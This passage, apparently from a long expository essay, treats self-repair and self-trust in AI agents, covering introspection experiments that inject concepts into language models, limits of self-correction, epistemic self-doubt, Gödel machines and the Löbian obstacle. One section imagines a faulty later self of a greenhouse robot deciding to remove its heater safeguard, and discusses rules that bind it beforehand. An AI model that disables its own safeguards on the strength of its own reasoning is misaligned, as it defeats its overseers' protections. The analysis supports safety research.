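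Ahmad and colleagues tested whether self-repair comes from backups that switch on only after damage, using four models that judged whether statements were true. They found the one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of each model's judgement, then varied the strength of that signal and measured the later components. Of the 81 components they examined, 68 responded steadily to the strength of the signal, whereas a backup that switched on only after damage would do nothing until the signal had weakened enough. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the components' contributions at strengths in between. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of task, so other kinds of compensation may exist elsewhere.

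Two other findings fit this explanation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether backup components respond to damage in general. Disabling three specific attention heads, which are small units within attention layers, revealed the backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Disabling other sets of three heads that harmed the output just as much gave a score of only 0.40. The backups therefore respond to which part is missing, not to how badly the model is doing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct one another on nearly every word, even in undamaged models.

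This compensation doesn't need a self-model, but it isn't self-repair, because the missing layer stays missing. It can also make a fault harder to find, because a test based only on the model's answers will underestimate the damage.

### Can language models detect faults in themselves?

An agent built around a language model could ask the model whether anything inside it has gone wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments on this that Anthropic published in 2025. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity that a word such as "bread" produced in a model, and subtracted the average pattern for other words. He then added the result to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought".

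Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

The model did much worse without a warning that someone might tamper with it, and real faults usually come without one. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had detected the injected word.

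Other researchers have repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used two of the largest, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports results for a smaller one at different stages of training:

| Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | about 20%, with the word named | 0 of 100 |
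| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 54% at the best layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 32% at the best layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) | 11% | 0% |
| The same model with its tendency to refuse requests removed | 64% | 7% |
| The same model before its training as an assistant | about 40% | 42% |

Before its training as an assistant, Gemma says "yes" about as often without an injection as with one, so its answers don't indicate whether there was an injection. The fifth row suggests that training also teaches models to deny having internal states, which hides some of what they can detect. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in another Qwen model. Showing the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms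 rose by only 0.6%.

Detecting a disturbance is much easier for these models than identifying it. Qwen3-235B named the injected word correctly in only 14% of trials, even at the layer where it did best. When it named a wrong word, that word was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. A repair based on such a guess would often change the wrong thing.

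Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting the Disturbance* that a small Llama model seemed to detect injections in yes-or-no tests only because they made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The same model could still pick out which of ten sentences the researchers had disturbed, with up to 88% accuracy compared with 10% for guessing, but only when the disturbance was in its early layers. Later disturbances left too few layers to turn the signal into an answer. The network's own processing also steadily weakened the disturbance, so here too, smoothing out a fault removed evidence of it.

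*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with disturbances more like hardware faults than injected words are. The researchers added meaningless noise to a model's activity or set parts of it to zero. All eight models could tell which of two sentences had been disturbed, most of them perfectly at high enough strengths. They could still answer simple questions about the sentences at these strengths, so the damage was detectable before it became disabling. When judging a single sentence, no model gave false alarms more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most detected at least 66% of the disturbances that set activity to zero and at least 96% of those that added noise.

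However, finding a disturbance may not take much self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify from a model's activity which of nine sentences they had disturbed. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of its main training, the model was right 90% of the time. The classifier beat chance even on networks with random weights. The information is so easy to read that a model could learn to report it without being able to inspect anything else about itself.

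Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more serious problem for repair. They added trials in which they left the model's activity alone but told it in the prompt to be obsessed with some topic. The models often reported these prompts as injections. Even when "manipulated prompt" was offered as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell manipulated prompts from injections. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting anything unusual, whatever its source. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting an internal change counts as introspection if the change itself causes the report through internal processing.

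That dispute is partly about the word "introspection". Whatever the ability is called, a repair system has to distinguish faults in itself from faults in its surroundings. When the greenhouse robot's sensor read 60 degrees, the robot needed a second thermometer to determine whether the sensor was faulty or the greenhouse was really that hot.

The detection rates also limit how useful a model's report can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot's language model has a fault, and the model detects 20% of faults and never gives a false alarm. If the model reports no fault, the probability falls only to about 8%. Alarms are more informative, but 100 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, if only one check in a thousand coincided with a fault, about 98% of alarms would be false.

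Models also describe their general behaviour less well than one might expect. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared how twelve models described their behaviour with how they behaved on nine sets of tests. The descriptions were generic, and those from more capable models were no better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that models can have information about themselves that outsiders lack, but only on some tasks and under favourable conditions.

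### Correcting answers without outside feedback

An agent that can't inspect its parts might still notice and correct its mistakes. But when Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their own answers without telling them whether the answers were right (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2024), GPT-4 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Its accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second.

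Zhang and colleagues cite related findings from the same period. Gains from repeated self-review usually stop after a few rounds, and models often fail to correct an error even when someone points out where it is. A mistaken review can also strengthen a false belief.

These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do better. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trained models on their own attempts at correction and rewarded them when the final answer was right. The models then improved their answers on a second attempt without any feedback on the first. Developers have since used similar rewards to train reasoning models, which often correct their own mistaken steps while working on a problem.

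This training still needs an outside source of right answers, even if the finished model can work without one. It also teaches the model to correct its answers but not to repair the part that produced them. If the greenhouse robot's planner reverses two digits whenever it copies a temperature, a good reviewer may catch the wrong temperature every time without fixing the planner.

### Restoring a part and redesigning one

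The evidence supports a distinction between returning a part to a state known to work and giving it a design it has never had.

An agent can restore a part without understanding how it works or why it failed. It needs either a good copy of the part or a rule that leads back to the right state, along with some working machinery to make the change. The greenhouse robot could reinstall its planner from a backup every night without checking whether anything was wrong. Neural cellular automata similarly regrow a damaged image of a lizard by following a rule fixed during training.

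A self-model can reduce how much a robot loses when it restores itself from backups. Reinstalling the planner every night erases whatever the planner learnt that day, whereas a robot that can tell which part has failed, and when, can restore only that part, and only when it needs to. But a robot with enough good backups can repair itself without diagnosing the fault, provided it loses little by restoring them.

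Cully's robot does something between restoring and redesigning. It doesn't need to diagnose the damage because its designers prepared thousands of alternative gaits, but it can recover only if one of them works. Bongard's robot could work out a gait that nobody had prepared because its model could predict the results of movements it hadn't yet tried.

Redesign requires this kind of prediction or a great deal of testing. Since every backup of the greenhouse robot's world-model omits the moths, the robot needs a new world-model that works with its existing planner and memory. If it has an accurate self-model, it can predict whether a new version will work before installing it; otherwise, it can only install different versions and see what happens. Evolution redesigns organisms this way, without a self-model, but most of the variants fail, and a robot with one greenhouse could lose the crop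 on its first attempt.

To redesign its parts, an agent needs a self-model that contains more than a copy of its own code. The kind of self-description in Zhang and colleagues' theorem need not record what each part is for or how it might fail, so the robot could use one to reproduce its world-model perfectly and never discover the moths. Language models have also shown too little self-knowledge so far for redesign. They can sometimes report that something is unusual and roughly where, which might be enough to trigger a restoration from backup, but not to work out what a better part would look like.

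## Can an agent trust its own reasoning while knowing it may be faulty?

An agent that plans a repair from its self-model must rely on its own reasoning, which may also be faulty. David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739) that anyone who followed this thought through would end up believing nothing.

Hume observed that even a mathematician applying perfect rules sometimes makes mistakes. A careful reasoner should therefore check each conclusion against a record of how often similar ones were right, which lowers confidence a little. But the check is also reasoning and could be mistaken, so it needs its own check, which lowers confidence a little more. Hume thought an endless series of these reductions, however small, would leave "nothing of the original probability".

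Hume didn't think anyone could live by this argument. People can't help judging any more than they can help breathing, and after one or two rounds the doubts become too strained to affect them. He took this as evidence that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning. A program can apply the same rule a million times without strain, so for an artificial agent it matters whether the argument is correct.

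### When repeated doubts destroy confidence

Suppose the greenhouse robot predicts no frost tonight (claim A). Let B be the claim that the reasoning behind A was sound, C the claim that the reasoning behind B was sound, and so on. Many readers have taken Hume to be multiplying probabilities. If each claim contributes a factor of 0.9, the product falls below 10% after 22 factors and keeps shrinking towards zero.

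Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2020), in *The worst ever conceived by a man of genius*, point out that this multiplication leaves something out. There may be no frost even if the robot reasoned badly. The correct formula is a sum:

P(A) = P(A | B) P(B) + P(A | not B) P(not B)

In their example, each claim has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. If B is certain, P(A) is 0.9. If the robot doubts B but is certain of C, P(B) falls to 0.9 and P(A) to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.86. If it also doubts C, P(A) falls to 0.844. Each further doubt lowers P(A) by 0.4 times as much as the one before, and P(A) never falls below 5/6, or about 83%.

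More generally, if each claim has probability a when the next is true and b when it is false, P(A) approaches b/(1 − a + b). Hume's conclusion follows if a is less than 1 and b is zero. Setting b to zero means that bad reasoning at any level always leads to a false conclusion at the level below. If b is 0.01 and a is still 0.9, the limit is about 9%. The regress therefore doesn't always reduce confidence to zero, but it can reduce it greatly for an agent whose faulty reasoning is almost never right by luck.

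An infinite product of probabilities below 1 doesn't always shrink to zero. For example, 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 and so on approaches about 0.89, because each new doubt is much smaller than the last. The philosopher W. V. Quine criticised Hume for missing such cases, though Peijnenburg and Atkinson reply that Hume wasn't discussing doubts that fade so quickly.

Hume also assumed that every doubt lowers confidence. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012), in *Skepticism about Reasoning*, object that a reasoner can err by being too cautious. Suppose the robot is 90% confident, is 80% sure that it reasoned well, and thinks the right confidence level would be 60% if it didn't. Its confidence should fall to 84%. Now suppose it is 80% confident, is 70% sure that it reasoned well, and thinks the right level would otherwise be 95%. Its confidence should rise to about 85%. Doubting an earlier doubt can also restore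 some of the confidence it removed. Roush and colleagues conclude that the effect of a doubt depends on facts about the reasoner's actual errors, which logic alone can't supply.

Peter Millican makes a more basic objection in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*. He denies that reason obliges anyone to keep repeating the doubt.

### Trusting a later self

An agent often has to decide how far to trust what it will think later. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this in 1984, called the reflection principle:

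P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x

If the robot learnt that tomorrow it will be 80% confident that the seedlings have mould, it should be 80% confident now. This is sensible if tomorrow it will have all of today's evidence and more, and will reason well.

The principle fails if the later self may be broken. Suppose overheating makes the planner report 99% confidence in whatever claim it considers. The robot then learns nothing about the seedlings from knowing that the overheated planner will be 99% confident they have mould. An agent made of fallible parts therefore can't defer to every later self, and needs a way to account for evidence of faults.

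### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own thinking higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a standard example. Aisha is flying an unpressurised plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence makes this conclusion 99% likely. She then notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning even though people still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

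David Christensen argues that Aisha should become much less confident, although she has learnt nothing new about the fuel. He also argues that she must set her calculation aside when judging whether she is impaired. Otherwise she could reason that the gauges show enough fuel, that she concluded there is enough, and that the altitude therefore hasn't affected her. A faulty checker that relied on its own output could pass its own test in the same way.

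Maria Lasonen-Aarnio disagrees, because the altitude has no bearing on how much fuel is in the tank. On her view, the gauges still support Aisha's conclusion, so she should stay confident in it while also believing that her confidence is probably unjustified. Sophie Horowitz replies that this would permit an absurd argument. After many such flights, Aisha could count each of her conclusions as correct and infer from this perfect record that she had never been impaired.

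Christensen's advice is hard to apply when the doubt is very broad. If the robot set aside the work of every part that might be faulty, it would have nothing left to assess the doubt with. Christensen and Katia Vavova avoid this problem by distinguishing two rules. Under the stricter rule, an agent gives up a belief unless it has independent reason to trust the thinking behind it, which leads to doubt about nearly everything. Under the more lenient rule, it gives up the belief only if it has independent reason to think it is mistaken. The robot could follow the lenient rule by trusting its planner until another part produced evidence against it, but it would then keep trusting a planner whose fault no other part could detect.

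An agent may also come to doubt the rule it uses to handle doubts. If following the rule leads the agent to abandon it, the agent loses its reason for doing so. Adam Elga exempts such rules from doubt. Christensen instead accepts that an agent may sometimes have to follow a rule it reasonably doubts.

### Being rational and doubting it

Higher-order evidence can mislead an agent whose reasoning is perfectly good. In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, Elga (2013) imagines a perfectly rational pilot called Bill. Ground control warns him of a 99% chance that his oxygen will soon drop and make his reasoning slightly worse. His oxygen and reasoning both stay normal. Until ground control tells him so, he should still doubt that he is perfectly rational, because it would be overconfident to be certain that his reasoning was unaffected.

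One objection to self-doubt as a policy is that a sound agent that heeds warnings about its reasoning will sometimes weaken conclusions that were right. Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield point out that this is predictable, because higher-order evidence tends to lead an ideal reasoner away from what its other evidence supports. But an agent can't follow a policy of heeding warnings only when it is impaired, because it can't tell when it is. In *Dispossessing Defeat*, Javier González de Prado argues that an agent that becomes cautious in response to misleading self-doubt doesn't fail to respond properly to its reasons.

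Bill's case also causes trouble for a principle called Rational Reflection, which applies van Fraassen's idea to ideal reasoning instead of a later self. Let P be the agent's own probabilities and P′ any set of probabilities that might be the ideally rational one for it to have:

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H)

An agent that is unsure which probabilities are ideal should average the candidates. If it thinks the ideal probability of rain is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, it should use 80%.

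Elga proves that this principle rules out Bill's kind of doubt. Let H be the claim "P′ is ideal". The left side of the equation is then 1, because any claim is certain given itself. The right side must also be 1, so P′ must assign probability 1 to its own ideality. This is true of every candidate, so an agent that follows the principle must believe that an ideal reasoner would have no doubt about what is rational, and Bill is a counterexample to that.

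Elga's revised principle gives the candidate the same information before deferring to it:

P(H | P′ is ideal) = P′(H | P′ is ideal)

*Evidence* (Dorst, 2016) illustrates the difference between the original principle and Elga's with three engineers who share the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois is 50% confident, Hiedi is 90% confident, and Mil, who is unsure which of them is right, is 70% confident. Suppose Mil learns that 70% was the rational response to their evidence. Under the original principle, she should stay at 70%. But she had raised her figure partly out of respect for Hiedi, and she now knows that Hiedi was wrong. She should therefore drop, in this example to 60%, as Elga's principle implies.

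### Dorst's Trust principle

Dorst accepts Elga's principle but argues that it is too weak. His example is a clock with no numbers and a single hand that can point to any of twelve hours. Suppose that after a quick glance, an observer's evidence makes the true hour and its two neighbours equally likely. If the hand points to 2, the observer should give 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/3 each, so the probability that the hour is odd is 2/3, although 2 is even. The same thing happens at every hour, so the evidence always favours the wrong answer about whether the hour is odd or even. The observer could know this before looking, yet Elga's principle allows it.

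Dorst proposes a principle called Trust, which excludes such cases. Here P′(A) is the probability of A on the evidence:

P(A | P′(A) ≥ t) ≥ t

In words, given that the evidence makes A at least 80% likely, A is at least 80% likely. Dorst's full version requires this to remain true after the agent learns any further fact. The clock example violates the principle because the hour is never odd when the evidence makes "odd" 2/3 likely. Because Trust sets only a minimum, it leaves room for doubt about what the evidence supports. Dorst also shows that Trust characterises when evidence is valuable, meaning that an agent can expect the evidence to make its beliefs more accurate and its decisions better.

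The Trust principle concerns what the evidence supports, which a broken reasoner may be unable to work out. The greenhouse robot also needs to know how far to trust the answers its planner actually gives.

### Recalibrating to a track record

Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), gives a rule for this. Suppose an agent believes a claim q to degree n, and learns that when it believes such claims to degree n they are true with probability z. It should then change its confidence to z:

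P_new(q) = P_old(q | P_old(q) = n and PR(q | P_old(q) = n) = z) = z

PR stands for objective probability, such as a long-run frequency. The justification is that an agent's confidence in a claim should match its estimate of the claim's objective probability.

For example, suppose the robot's planner is 95% confident that there will be no frost. It was equally confident on 200 earlier evenings, and there was no frost on 160 of them, so the robot should lower its confidence to 80%. If there had been no frost on 198 of those evenings, it should raise its confidence to 99%.

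An agent often has too few records to know its success rate. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to such cases by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose a pilot is 99% confident that she has enough fuel, but the risk of hypoxia makes her only 50% sure that this figure is reliable. If it isn't reliable, she has no idea what the right figure is, so she uses 50%. Her new confidence is

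0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 74.5%.

If she were only 30% sure that her figure was reliable, the result would be about 65%. If she had started at 70% confidence instead of 99%, the same 50% doubt would have lowered it only to 60%. Aisha's case is worse because she knows that half of all pilots at her altitude get the answer wrong, not just that half may be impaired. Under Roush's original rule, her confidence should drop to about 50%.

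Recalibration could start Hume's regress again, since the new figure of 80% is also a judgement that may be wrong. Roush replies that the agent should recalibrate again only if it has new evidence about its reliability. To do so, the robot would need records of evenings when it was first 95% confident and then corrected this to 80%. Each further round requires more specific records, so the evidence soon runs out, and the agent should then stop recalibrating.

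A 1982 result by the statistician Philip Dawid seems to rule out any such correction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt*, a forecaster with consistent probabilities must not revise its forecasts because of a finite track record, however bad the record looks. Roush's approach avoids this problem by giving the agent separate beliefs about its own reliability. This works only if the agent knows its own degrees of belief imperfectly, which is a realistic assumption for an embedded agent.

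The rule can't settle every conflict between parts. If two planners are each right 90% of the time, and one predicts frost while the other predicts none, their predictions can't both be 90% likely, so the robot can't apply the rule to both. Roush concludes that the robot needs more information about this particular case. Similarly, when two units fail each other's tests, the results don't show which of them is faulty.

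Damage and repair also make old records less useful. If a memory cell fails today, the planner's 200 evenings of good forecasts came from a version that no longer exists. An agent that often modifies itself may never build up a long record for its current version.

### Logical induction

An agent can also be unsure about mathematics, including what its own program will output. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of every mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even one that would take a year of computing to check. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to such claims before it has time to settle them. For example, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7.

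"Logical Induction" explains what a logical inductor is through a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the claim, so a probability of 50% means that anyone can buy or sell at 50 cents. A slow process proves theorems one by one as trading continues. Traders are programs that choose their trades in polynomial time, which roughly means efficiently. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

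This explains why a logical inductor comes to trust its later judgements. Suppose it kept pricing certain claims at 60 cents while expecting their prices to rise above 90 cents within a month. A trader could forever keep buying them at 60 cents and selling them a month later. Since unlimited profits are impossible, the inductor must eventually stop making this mistake.

The exact result covers any efficiently computable sequences of claims φ_n, thresholds p_n and small positive margins δ_n, with one of each for every day n. Let f(n) be a day later than n. (The time needed to compute f(n) must be at most polynomial in f(n).) Let I_n be 0 if the price of φ_n on day f(n) is at most p_n, 1 if it is above p_n + δ_n, and in proportion between the two. Let T_n be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false, and let E_n be the reasoner's expectation on day n. Then

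E_n(T_n × I_n) ≥ p_n × E_n(I_n) − ε_n,

where the error ε_n shrinks to zero as n grows. Provided E_n(I_n) doesn't itself shrink to zero, this means that given a later price above p_n, the reasoner's present probability for the claim is at least p_n, apart from a vanishing error. The result resembles Dorst's Trust principle, with the reasoner's own future probability in place of what the evidence supports.

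I_n rises gradually because a sharp cut-off would bring back the paradoxes of self-prediction. Consider a claim that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders could exploit any price clearly above or below 50 cents, so a logical inductor's price for such claims approaches 50 cents. Similarly, a reflective oracle answers with a fair coin toss when a robot asks what it will do and then does the opposite.

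Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, doesn't choose what to reason about, and may take extremely long to reach the behaviour described in the theorems. The self-trust result holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. The sequence of prices would still count as a logical inductor if those on the first million days were replaced with nonsense.

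More importantly for an agent that can break, the theorem's later price is the one the algorithm would calculate if it ran correctly. A computer with a damaged chip may display a different number, and the theorem gives no reason to trust that number. An agent that wanted to prove that its later self is reliable, not just assign this a high probability, would also face Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about itself.

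### Rules that bind a later self

An agent that expects some of its later selves to be broken can restrict in advance what they may do. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argues for "ethical injunctions", rules that an agent keeps even when it has a seemingly good argument for breaking them, because the argument is more likely to come from a mistake than to be right.

Suppose the greenhouse robot has a safeguard that turns off the heater at 40 degrees, and a later version of the robot concludes that it should remove the safeguard. Assume for illustration that:

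- 1% of later selves are broken;
- half of the broken ones conclude that the safeguard should go;
- 0.1% of the sound ones reach the same conclusion.

Out of 100,000 later selves, 1,000 are broken, and 500 of these want to remove the safeguard. Of the 99,000 sound ones, 99 want to remove it. A self that wants to remove the safeguard is therefore broken with probability 500/599, or about 83%. Removing it would be worthwhile on average only if a sound self gained about five times as much as a broken self lost.

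The result depends heavily on how rarely sound reasoning leads to the conclusion. If 1% of sound selves wanted to remove the safeguard, there would be 990 of them for every 500 broken selves that wanted to, and the probability that a self wanting to remove it was broken would fall to about 34%. A binding rule therefore suits a step like disabling the heater's cut-off better than a step like adjusting a sensor, which a healthy robot often has good reason to take.

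One objection is that the later self has to do this calculation with the mind it is supposed to suspect. A fault could affect the numbers as easily as it affected the conclusion about the safeguard. If the broken robot believed that only 0.01% of later selves were broken, the same calculation would give it about a 5% chance of being broken, and it would go ahead.

The reply is that the agent should do the calculation beforehand, while it is probably sound and isn't facing a tempting argument for removing the safeguard. It can see that most of the later selves who want to remove the safeguard will be broken, so it can adopt a rule against removing it. The later self then has to follow the rule but doesn't have to work out whether it is itself broken.

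This helps only if the fault leaves the rule and the part that enforces it intact, and if the robot was sound when it adopted the rule. If a flipped bit had already changed its target temperature to 54 degrees, the robot might adopt a rule that protected the wrong target. Even a good rule forces the 99 sound selves to keep a safeguard that they may be right to remove, unless they can persuade the owner to remove it.

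### Wisdom tournaments

The safeguard calculation requires estimates of how often broken and sound reasoners reach a given conclusion. Yudkowsky's "wisdom tournaments" could help supply them. In these exercises, an agent works through problems while its reasoning contains deliberate errors, which lets it measure how reliable it is when its reasoning is faulty.

The greenhouse robot could run copies of its planner in a simulated greenhouse, impairing some so that they reverse digits, lose log entries or have a changed goal record. Suppose 500 of 1,000 impaired copies proposed removing the heater's safeguard, compared with 10 of 10,000 unimpaired ones. These results would give the 50% and 0.1% in the calculation. The 1% has to come from records of how often real planners break, because the robot chose how many copies to impair.

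The tournaments would also extend Roush's method to conditions for which the robot has no track record. Even if it had never lost part of its log, it could learn from simulations that when one entry in a hundred is missing, its 95% forecasts are right only 70% of the time. If it later found gaps in the log, it would know roughly how much to lower its confidence. It could also learn which habits, such as asking the owner before an irreversible step, still work when its reasoning is poor.

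Rare mistakes take many runs to measure. If none of 1,000 unimpaired copies proposed removing the safeguard, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, three times the figure in the calculation.

The choice of errors is a more serious difficulty. The robot can introduce only faults that it or its designers have thought of, and real faults may affect its reasoning differently. A design fault already in the planner would be in every copy, including those the robot counts as unimpaired. If the planner ignored the danger of overheating, the supposedly unimpaired copies might often propose removing the safeguard, and the robot would conclude that this was normal for an unimpaired planner.

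## Can an agent prove that a change to its own reasoning is safe?

The greenhouse robot can run only a limited number of simulations, so it may miss a rare mistake. A proof covers every case. If the robot proves that a planner never runs the heater above 40 degrees, it doesn't have to test the planner at 41, 42 and 43 degrees. It could therefore require a proof before changing any of its parts, including the part that looks for proofs.

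### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an agent that works this way. It starts with a program that deals with the outside world, which can be as crude as the designer likes, and a program that searches for proofs. Its memory also holds axioms, the statements that proofs may take for granted. They describe:

- how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- what the machine knows about its environment;
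- what its actions cost and which inputs count as rewards;
- its own initial code, which it can store without an infinite regress for the same reason that a quine can;
- its utility function, the quantity it should maximise.

The searcher produces possible rewrites of the machine's code, and for each one it looks for a proof that

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of carrying on as before.

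When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem rules out settling for the first small improvement, because "carrying on as before" includes searching for more rewrites. If waiting another hour would lead to a much better rewrite, the inequality is false and the machine shouldn't be able to prove it.

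The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't contradict one another. But its proof also needs them to be true, and consistent axioms can be false. For example, "Memory never changes unless an instruction writes to it" causes no contradiction, but it is false of any real chip, and a machine that used it as an axiom could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

A single bit flip could do even more damage. Schmidhuber lets the machine read part of its memory and add what it finds as a theorem, with precautions against reading a value while it is changing. Suppose the machine reads a stored temperature of 22 degrees at noon, and then a cosmic ray flips one bit and changes the record to 54. At one o'clock the machine reads 54, but because no instruction has written to the record, it can also prove from its axioms that the record is still 22. In standard logic a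 contradiction implies every statement, so the machine can prove that any rewrite is useful, including one that erases its planner. Axioms that gave each bit a small chance of flipping would avoid the contradiction, but the machine would still be checking its proofs on hardware that makes errors.

The search can also be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries many proof-writing programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time. If the right program is ten instructions long and there are 20 possible instructions, that program gets about one ten-trillionth of the search time. The machine can speed up its searcher, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

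A Gödel machine ignores any change that it can't prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber thinks this shouldn't worry anyone, because people couldn't do much with an unprovable improvement either. But engineers often adopt changes that have merely done well in tests, and a Gödel machine would have to prove that the tests justified the change.

### Löb's theorem

A rewrite usually leaves the machine with a proof searcher that will make more rewrites. To show that the first rewrite is good, the machine generally has to show that the later ones will be good too. It therefore needs to trust its own proofs, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits how far it can.

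Let T be a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules of proof, and suppose it is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for "T proves P". T can express this statement because a proof is a string of symbols, which a number can encode. One might expect T to prove □P → P, or "if T proves P, then P is true", for every P. Löb's theorem states that it can do so only where it has no need to:

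If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The proof uses three facts about T:

- If T proves P, it also proves □P, because it can check the proof.
- T proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- T proves □P → □□P.

It also uses a sentence L that refers to itself, built much like a quine. T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P, which means "if T proves L, then P".

Now suppose that T proves □P → P. T can then reason as follows:

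1. Suppose □L. Then T also proves □L → P, because that is equivalent to L.
2. By the third fact, T proves □L as well. Combining the two gives □P.
3. Since □P → P, it follows that P. So □L → P.
4. That is equivalent to L, so L is true.

T has now proved L, so by the first fact it also proves □L. Step 3 then gives P.

Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, or equivalently that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

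### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this result to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose the greenhouse robot acts only when T proves that an action is safe, and it considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. It can easily prove that

if the successor takes action b, then T proves that b is safe.

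The robot needs to conclude that b is safe. To do that for every possible b, it would have to prove that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about a given b only if it also proves that b is safe. If T proves only true statements and b would kill the plants, T can't prove that b is safe. The robot therefore can't approve the successor, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does. For the same reason, it couldn't approve replacing a damaged checker with a perfect copy of the original.

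The robot could prove its successor safe if it could list everything the successor will do and prove each action safe in advance. But such a successor would be of little use, since its purpose is to work out things the robot hasn't. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* uses the term Vingean reflection for trusting a future self to pursue one's goals intelligently without being able to predict exactly what it will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

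Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle requires a theory of self-trust to allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's actions. Such an agent can reason in general about "every action the successor takes", but not about a specific action, such as opening the vent at noon on Tuesday.

Schmidhuber correctly argues that any proof in favour of a rewrite automatically covers all the rewrites that follow from it, but this makes the proof harder to find. If the new version will also act on proofs in the same system, the machine faces the Löbian obstacle whenever it needs to show that those proofs can be trusted.

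### Ever weaker systems

One way around the obstacle is to give each agent a stronger system than its successor. If T1 contains everything in T0, plus the axiom that whatever T0 proves is true, then an agent that uses T1 can approve a successor that uses T0. An agent that uses T2, built from T1 in the same way, can approve a successor that uses T1, and so on.

The drawback is that an agent that starts with T100 can pass through at most 100 successors of this kind, each reasoning in a weaker system than the last. If the greenhouse robot modified itself once a week, it would reach T0 in less than two years, and from then on it could no longer approve a successor that acts on proofs. Each modification would also leave it able to prove less, when the usual purpose of self-modification is to become more capable.

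Simply letting the agent trust its successors creates a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the robot has to press a button, but can do it on any day. Each morning it reasons that tomorrow's robot will either press the button or have a proof that a later robot will. Since it trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves it for another day. Tomorrow's robot reasons the same way, so no robot ever presses it. Each robot has proved something false, but no contradiction ever appears because on any given day the button could still be pressed later.

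MIRI says a successful theory has to avoid both of these problems. It adds that the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that accept any plan above some threshold.

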